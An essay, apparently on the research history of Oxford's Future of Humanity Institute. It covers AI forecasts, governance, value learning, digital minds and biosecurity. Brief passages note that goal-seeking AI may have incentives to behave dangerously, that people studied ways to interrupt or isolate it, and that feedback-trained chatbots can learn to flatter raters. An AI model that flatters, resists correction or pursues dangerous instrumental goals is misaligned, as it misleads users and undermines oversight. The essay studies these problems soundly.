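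Five years later, Dafoe still treated it as an open question whether a small lead is more dangerous than a large one. He pointed to a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. The D/e result follows from one set of assumptions, so it is not a sound basis for predicting what a particular laboratory will do.

### When would advanced AI arrive?

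The first question in the hiring notices was what AI would be able to do, and when. FHI tried to answer it through a survey, released in 2017, in which Katja Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Together, the 352 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. Dafoe reports that the typical respondent put the chance at about 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty. Most thought the outcome was very likely to be good, but most also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

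Dafoe warned that these researchers had no known track record as forecasters. Their survey answers also gave reason for doubt, because they put a 50% chance of machines taking over every occupation more than 70 years later than a 50% chance of machines taking over every task, although the two questions are nearly the same.

The forecasts now look too slow. Sandberg notes that timelines got shorter when Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 2,778 researchers put the even chance of machines being better than people at everything at 2047. Some smaller milestones also came early. Respondents to the first survey had expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do so in late 2022. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that AI systems failed at simple common-sense questions, but by late 2026 they were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics.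 This progress is a good reason not to plan around 2061, though it doesn't refute the original forecast. No machine is yet better than people at everything, and the typical respondent gave that only a 10% chance of happening by now.

### Misuse, and who gets the money

FHI also held a workshop in 2017 on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many others, made four broad recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should let the risk of misuse affect what they work on, and should warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. And a wider range of people should join the discussion.

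These recommendations are mostly about who should talk to whom, and a legislator could not turn them directly into law. That was reasonable when so little was settled, and it fits Flynn's view that detailed proposals would have been premature.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, was much more specific. Its basic idea, already in Dafoe's agenda, is that people may be more willing to share a fortune before anyone knows who will have it. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world economic output, and the share would rise with the profits. One percent of world output is more than a trillion dollars a year, so the promise would cost most companies almost nothing when they signed it.

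The clause could also make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it would lower enmity, because teams would mind losing less if the winner had to share its winnings. But this works only if the other teams believe the promise, and they have reason to doubt it. The promise is easy to make while profits on that scale are unlikely, but hard to enforce once a company has them. The company would then be one of the most powerful organisations in history, with a strong incentive to move the money out of reach or fight the contract in court.

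### Leaving Oxford

GovAI became independent in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry. Sandberg says the team wanted to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. According to GovAI's own announcement, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior role, and Oxford would not let him hold both posts. GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his Oxford appointment, so it chose to become a nonprofit. It added that a nonprofit would have less administration and that most of its members already worked elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible, because the bureaucracy made leaving attractive and Dafoe's new job forced the decision.

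The job also created a conflict of interest. One question in Dafoe's agenda is how far states should control AI companies, and GovAI planned to keep him as a co-leader while he worked for one. After a reader raised this, GovAI said people would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict, and it later published a policy on conflicts of interest. When GovAI relaunched, Dafoe was its president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was in charge, as he still is.

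Its focus has shifted since then. In early 2019, GovAI's *About us* page gave its subject as the political challenges of AI that might one day matter as much as the industrial revolution. By September 2025, GovAI was concentrating on the threats to security from general-purpose AI systems, including those already in use. It listed four questions:

- How can developers make responsible decisions about building and releasing these systems?
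- How can governments use regulation to make developers and users behave responsibly?
- What can international coordination do to reduce the risks?
- How do decisions about access to computing power shape what happens?

All four questions have roots in Dafoe's agenda. He had asked what stops a laboratory from cutting corners, what legal tools a state could use, how countries could avoid or end a race, and whether anyone should restrict access to computing power. Much of the list now falls under what had been the policy heading. GovAI also supports some work on unemployment, inequality and privacy, and counts forecasting among its staff's skills, but these are no longer main questions. Neither is ideal governance, which Dafoe called the least developed cluster in 2018.

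## What did the AI safety, digital minds and biosecurity researchers ask?

FHI's technical safety researchers studied how to build advanced AI that people could control, while its governance group studied who would control it. FHI's 2019 hiring notice gave the safety researchers' long-term goal as "safe, robust AGI systems that are aligned with human values". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

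FHI was hiring in every area of AI safety but named four interests. Two were theoretical. The first was models of causal influence, which can show what an AI system has an incentive to interfere with. The second was the limits of value learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback. FHI also wanted experimental work on training neural networks to break complex tasks into simpler ones, and on making the networks more robust to large errors.

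Value learning matters because intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions. Sandberg lists this among the ideas FHI helped formalise, along with the argument that many different goals would give a system reasons to behave dangerously. FHI researchers also studied ways to isolate a powerful AI and to make sure people could interrupt or correct it.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

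Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions. It represents the goals as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Most versions assume that people choose the actions that best serve their goals, apart from random mistakes. But real mistakes follow patterns, so a system has to infer both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second unknown the planner and prove that a system cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

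They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation. Take a man who plays chess and always wins. At least three accounts fit every move he makes:

- He wants to win, and he picks good moves.
- He wants to lose, and he is so bad at it that he always picks moves that win.
- He doesn't want anything, and just happens to move the pieces that way.

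The first two accounts have opposite planners and opposite reward functions. Suppose a planner p turns the reward function R into the man's behaviour. The opposite planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Watching more games won't show which account is right, since all three predict the same moves. An AI that acted on a guess could do great harm, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

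Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but this doesn't rule out the second and third accounts, perverse as they look. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account has to reproduce the man's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Adding "and he wants nothing" to that program takes only a few extra lines, so the empty account is about as simple as an account can be. The account in which he wants to lose is only a couple of minus signs longer than the one in which he wants to win.

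The true account is probably longer than the empty one, because it has to separate the man's wishes from his mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true account is longer but don't prove it. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that makes any chosen account short. But the tie between a reward function and its opposite would hold even if the true account were simple.

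People read one another's wishes all the time and often agree on what someone wants, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". A common one in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the better an option is for them, the more likely they are to choose it. This rules out the chess player who wants to lose, but it also treats a habitual mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a less rigid approach that starts from noisy rationality and lets the model of the planner adapt to the data. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answering is also behaviour, and the system has to assume that they know what they want and answer sincerely.

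Chatbot developers make much the same assumption when they train on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to score answers on the assumption that raters usually choose the one they value more. This produces useful systems, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's view that such methods can do well on well-specified problems. But the method has trouble when raters err in a consistent direction. If they tend to choose answers that flatter them, the comparisons can't show whether they want flattery or are misled by it. More comparisons won't settle that, so someone has to decide that being misled by flattery is a mistake.

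Eric Drexler, another FHI researcher, questioned whether advanced AI needed goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that a range of AI services could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks of a system that pursues goals. Sandberg thinks this anticipated many later developments in language models. Drexler's approach reduces the problem of giving AI the right goals, but a service that gives advice still needs some idea of what would help the person asking.

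### Super-beneficiaries

Research on value learning deals with human preferences, but FHI also studied what would follow if digital minds had interests of their own. The 2019 notice included the questions of which computations are conscious and what kinds of moral status digital minds have.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) mostly assume that some digital minds will matter morally and ask how strong their claims could be. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Suppose the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. If a month is worth as much to a digital mind as to a person, the energy does 120 times as much good when it goes to the digital minds.

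Low living costs are one of the nine routes they describe, and stronger pleasure is another. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers could design a mind without this imbalance. If well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind whose only desire is for someone to press a red button once. Because the routes suit different theories of well-being, someone who rejects one theory still has to consider the routes that fit the others.

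*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the paper conflates the claim that one digital mind could outweigh a human with the claim that a great many could do so together. This is a fair objection to the argument from fast copying, which makes the group large without making any member unusual. It doesn't apply to the energy example, where each digital mind needs only 1/120 as much energy as a person for a month of life.

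Large numbers of digital minds would strain ordinary institutions. If they could copy themselves and each copy received an equal basic income from a fixed budget, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. Giving every copy a vote would hand power to whoever made the most copies.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest agreeing on a compromise in advance, such as 99.99% of resources for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing under this split. If the future economy were a million times the size of today's, the human share would still be a hundred times today's whole economy. It would be hard to get an enormous and very capable majority to keep the bargain. Designers could make digital minds that want to keep it, but Shulman and Bostrom recognise that engineering someone's consent may be wrong in itself.

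In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. They add that equal status does not always require equal treatment, so a society could limit the political power of mass-produced copies. The principle is of little use without some way to tell which systems are conscious.

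### Which systems are conscious?

A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of consciousness, because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing about feelings. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research (2025)*, the philosopher David Chalmers considered such statements and three other possible signs of consciousness in language models, including conversational skill, and found none to be strong evidence yet.

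Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, looked at how systems work instead. Robert Long, one of the group's 19 members, led FHI's digital minds programme. The group assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. They then reviewed five families of scientific theories and drew out 14 "indicator properties" that an AI system might have.

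According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace with limited capacity broadcasts it to all of them. An AI system therefore meets this theory's criteria if it has specialised parts, a limited workspace and a broadcast that reaches every part. Butlin and colleagues checked existing systems and concluded that none was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

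The verdict on whether a system is conscious depends on the working assumption that computational functionalism is true. Someone who gives that assumption a 50% chance, and thinks a system would have a 20% chance of being conscious if it is true, should put the overall chance at 10% or more. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously (2024)*, which Long wrote with Patrick Butlin and others, includes a calculation that gives a system a 9–25% chance of being conscious. The calculation is meant to show that chances of this size are worth knowing about before deciding how to treat the system.

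One objection is that nobody has the evidence to make such judgements. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness (2024)* makes this objection both to people who think the right kind of AI would be conscious and to people who think AI on its current path is unlikely to be. Scientists developed their theories of consciousness by studying humans and other animals, and features that accompany consciousness in a brain might not be enough for it in a machine. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind (2026)* adds that a system could have many of the indicators of consciousness and still lack a subject to experience anything.

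These objections are good reasons to distrust any precise probability. They are weaker objections to comparing systems, which is what more recent work uses the evidence to do. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined a range of theories and perspectives and found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious. But that evidence was not decisive, and it was much weaker than the evidence against simpler AI systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends the indicator method to theories on which the body or the physical material matters as well as the computation.

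Other researchers have tried to forecast when digital minds will arrive. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They asked about computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent thought such minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle, and gave a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The respondents expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation.

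Most survey respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries would account for much of the total welfare in the first ten years. But the survey defined super-beneficiaries as minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define them by how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. A mind with a human's capacity for welfare that needed far fewer resources would meet only Shulman and Bostrom's definition.

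Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds important, and 18 of the 67 respondents worked on the subject. The date may not be badly biased, though, because in a larger survey they cite, AI researchers and the American public also gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of AI with subjective experience. As far as Caviola and Saad knew in 2025, no government had a plan for such AI, and Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly acknowledged the possibility.

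### What is it worth to prevent the worst pandemics?

FHI's biosecurity researchers also concentrated on the largest dangers. In a 2020 hiring notice, FHI asked for people interested in "biological risks which credibly threaten human civilization as a whole". The work ranged from assessing new technologies to policy against the spread of biological weapons. A sceptic could argue that the money should go to the smaller attacks and outbreaks that do happen, since no disease has ever wiped out humanity.

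Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, answer with a cost comparison. They consider spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards. Extending a World Bank estimate for pandemics, they assume that this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%. For extinction they assume a cut of only 1%, because anyone trying to cause it would probably design around medical defences. The cost of saving one year of life is then

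C / (N × L × R),

where C is the money spent, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the number of life-years each event destroys, and R is the proportion by which the spending reduces the risk. For extinction they put L at about 10^16, roughly ten billion people for 1.6 million years. That leaves N, which they estimate in three ways:

- An informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave median chances of extinction by 2100 of 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.
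- A risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens implied a chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year that such research would cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
- Deaths from wars and terrorism follow a regular pattern in which larger events are rarer. They extend the pattern to attacks and wars that kill more than five billion people, and assume that a tenth of the biological ones would end in extinction.

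| Threat | Expected number in a century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 1 to 10 people | 100 | $25 million to $250 million |
| Attack that kills 100 to 1,000 | 10 | $2.5 million to $25 million |
| Attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 |
| Extinction, from research risks | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 |
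| Extinction, from past wars and attacks | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 |

With the survey's 2%, for instance, the spending saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01, or two trillion life-years, at about 13 cents each.

Even the least favourable figure for extinction is about 150 times better than the most favourable one for ordinary attacks. This margin is smaller than it seems, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They call the figure of one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and if it were one in ten million, the ranges for research risks and the largest ordinary attacks would overlap. But they argue, as Ord and his colleagues had about particle accelerators, that uncertainty about a tiny risk usually means the real risk is higher.

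The result also depends on counting people who will live hundreds of thousands of years from now. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat the calculation with future benefits discounted at 5% a year. The survey estimate then gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept in health care. The other two estimates start at $190,000, which would make ordinary health care a better purchase. At that discount rate, the case for choosing biosecurity over ordinary health care therefore depends on an informal survey at a conference about global catastrophes, whose attendees were probably more worried than most people.

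They are more cautious than the table might suggest, and want more research on the risks before anyone commits large sums. They also point out some cheap opportunities. For example, the office that supports the treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. Another proposal in the same issue of the journal was to make laboratories insure themselves against the harm their research might do, or to include that risk in the price of a grant. The Future of Humanity Institute presented this as a way to settle the fierce debates over experiments that create dangerous flu viruses.

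### When should researchers keep a result secret?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom coined the term, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies it to scientists deciding what to publish. The same result may help one reader develop a treatment and another plan an attack, and there is no clear line between safe and dangerous findings.

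Openness can do harm in unexpected ways. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1920s, Japan concluded that the weapons were useful and started its own programme. But secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of a deadly toxin that existing antidotes apparently couldn't stop, and a journal let them withhold its genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence also kept other scientists from working on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually studied the toxin, their results contradicted the claim about the antidotes.

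Lewis and colleagues recommend thinking about the hazard before the research starts, because a late attempt to keep a result secret draws attention to it. Researchers should then ask how much the result would help people with good and bad intentions, and release it in whatever way gives the good ones the greatest advantage. If the only likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they may already know the result, so publishing it adds little risk. If there are many unskilled attackers, even a fairly obvious finding could give them help they needed. Researchers can also choose an option between full publication and silence, such as checking who gets access.

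This is sensible advice for a single careful laboratory, but several laboratories may have the same result, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful result as safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though all ten mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that researchers should defer to the judgement of the group or, better, build institutions for making the decision together.

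*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises against making something dangerous to prove a weakness in the software that screens orders for genetic material. Such a demonstration could be a crime and could also create a new information hazard.

### Policy advice and the pandemic

The biosecurity group spent much of its time advising people outside the university. On the group's page, the Future of Humanity Institute listed the US National Academy of Sciences and the UK Synthetic Biology Leadership Council among the bodies it had consulted with. Its researchers also directed safety and security for iGEM, an international competition in synthetic biology.

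In early 2020 the group noticed reports of a new coronavirus and warned the rest of FHI to prepare to work from home. According to Sandberg, FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Brauner and others estimated how well different government measures had slowed the spread of Covid-19, in a paper that became one of the institute's most widely cited. In 2021 FHI helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how the UK could prepare for extreme risks. The same year, David Manheim and Gregory Lewis published a list of past incidents, including laboratory escapes, in which human error or intent had exposed people to dangerous pathogens. Sandberg says the list helped inform the debate about whether Covid-19 had started with a laboratory escape, a question he still called "murky" in 2024.
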